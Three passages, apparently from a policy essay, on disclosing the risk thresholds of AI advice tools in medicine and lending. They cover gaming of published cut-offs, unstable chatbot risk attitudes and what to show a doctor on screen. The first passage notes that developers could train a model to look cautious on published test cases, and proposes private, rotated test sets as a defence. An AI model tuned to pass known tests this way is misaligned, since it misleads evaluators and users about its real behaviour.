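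The danger of gaming depends on who controls the information the system uses. A borrower who knows the income cut-off has a reason to overstate her income, but a patient can't change her blood test results. Developers could also game the rule by training a model to look cautious on a published set of test cases. An outside tester could reduce this risk by keeping its test cases private and replacing them regularly.

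Unstable measurements are a more serious problem for general chatbots. Their measured risk attitudes can change with the wording of a question, so a single official number would mislead users. A developer could instead publish the range of thresholds it found for a few common medical and financial questions, with the wordings it used, and repeat the tests for each new version. If the threshold for treating an infection ranged from 10% to 50%, the doctor would learn that she can infer little about the probability of infection from the advice to treat. Testing and publishing these ranges would cost a developer far more than reporting one alarm setting, so a duty to do so would make most sense for products marketed for medical or financial advice.

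A doctor with a patient waiting also will not read 31 source attributes. The hospital can study the full documentation when it buys the tool, and the screen can show the doctor just the infection rate at the alert's cut-off and the patient records the system used.
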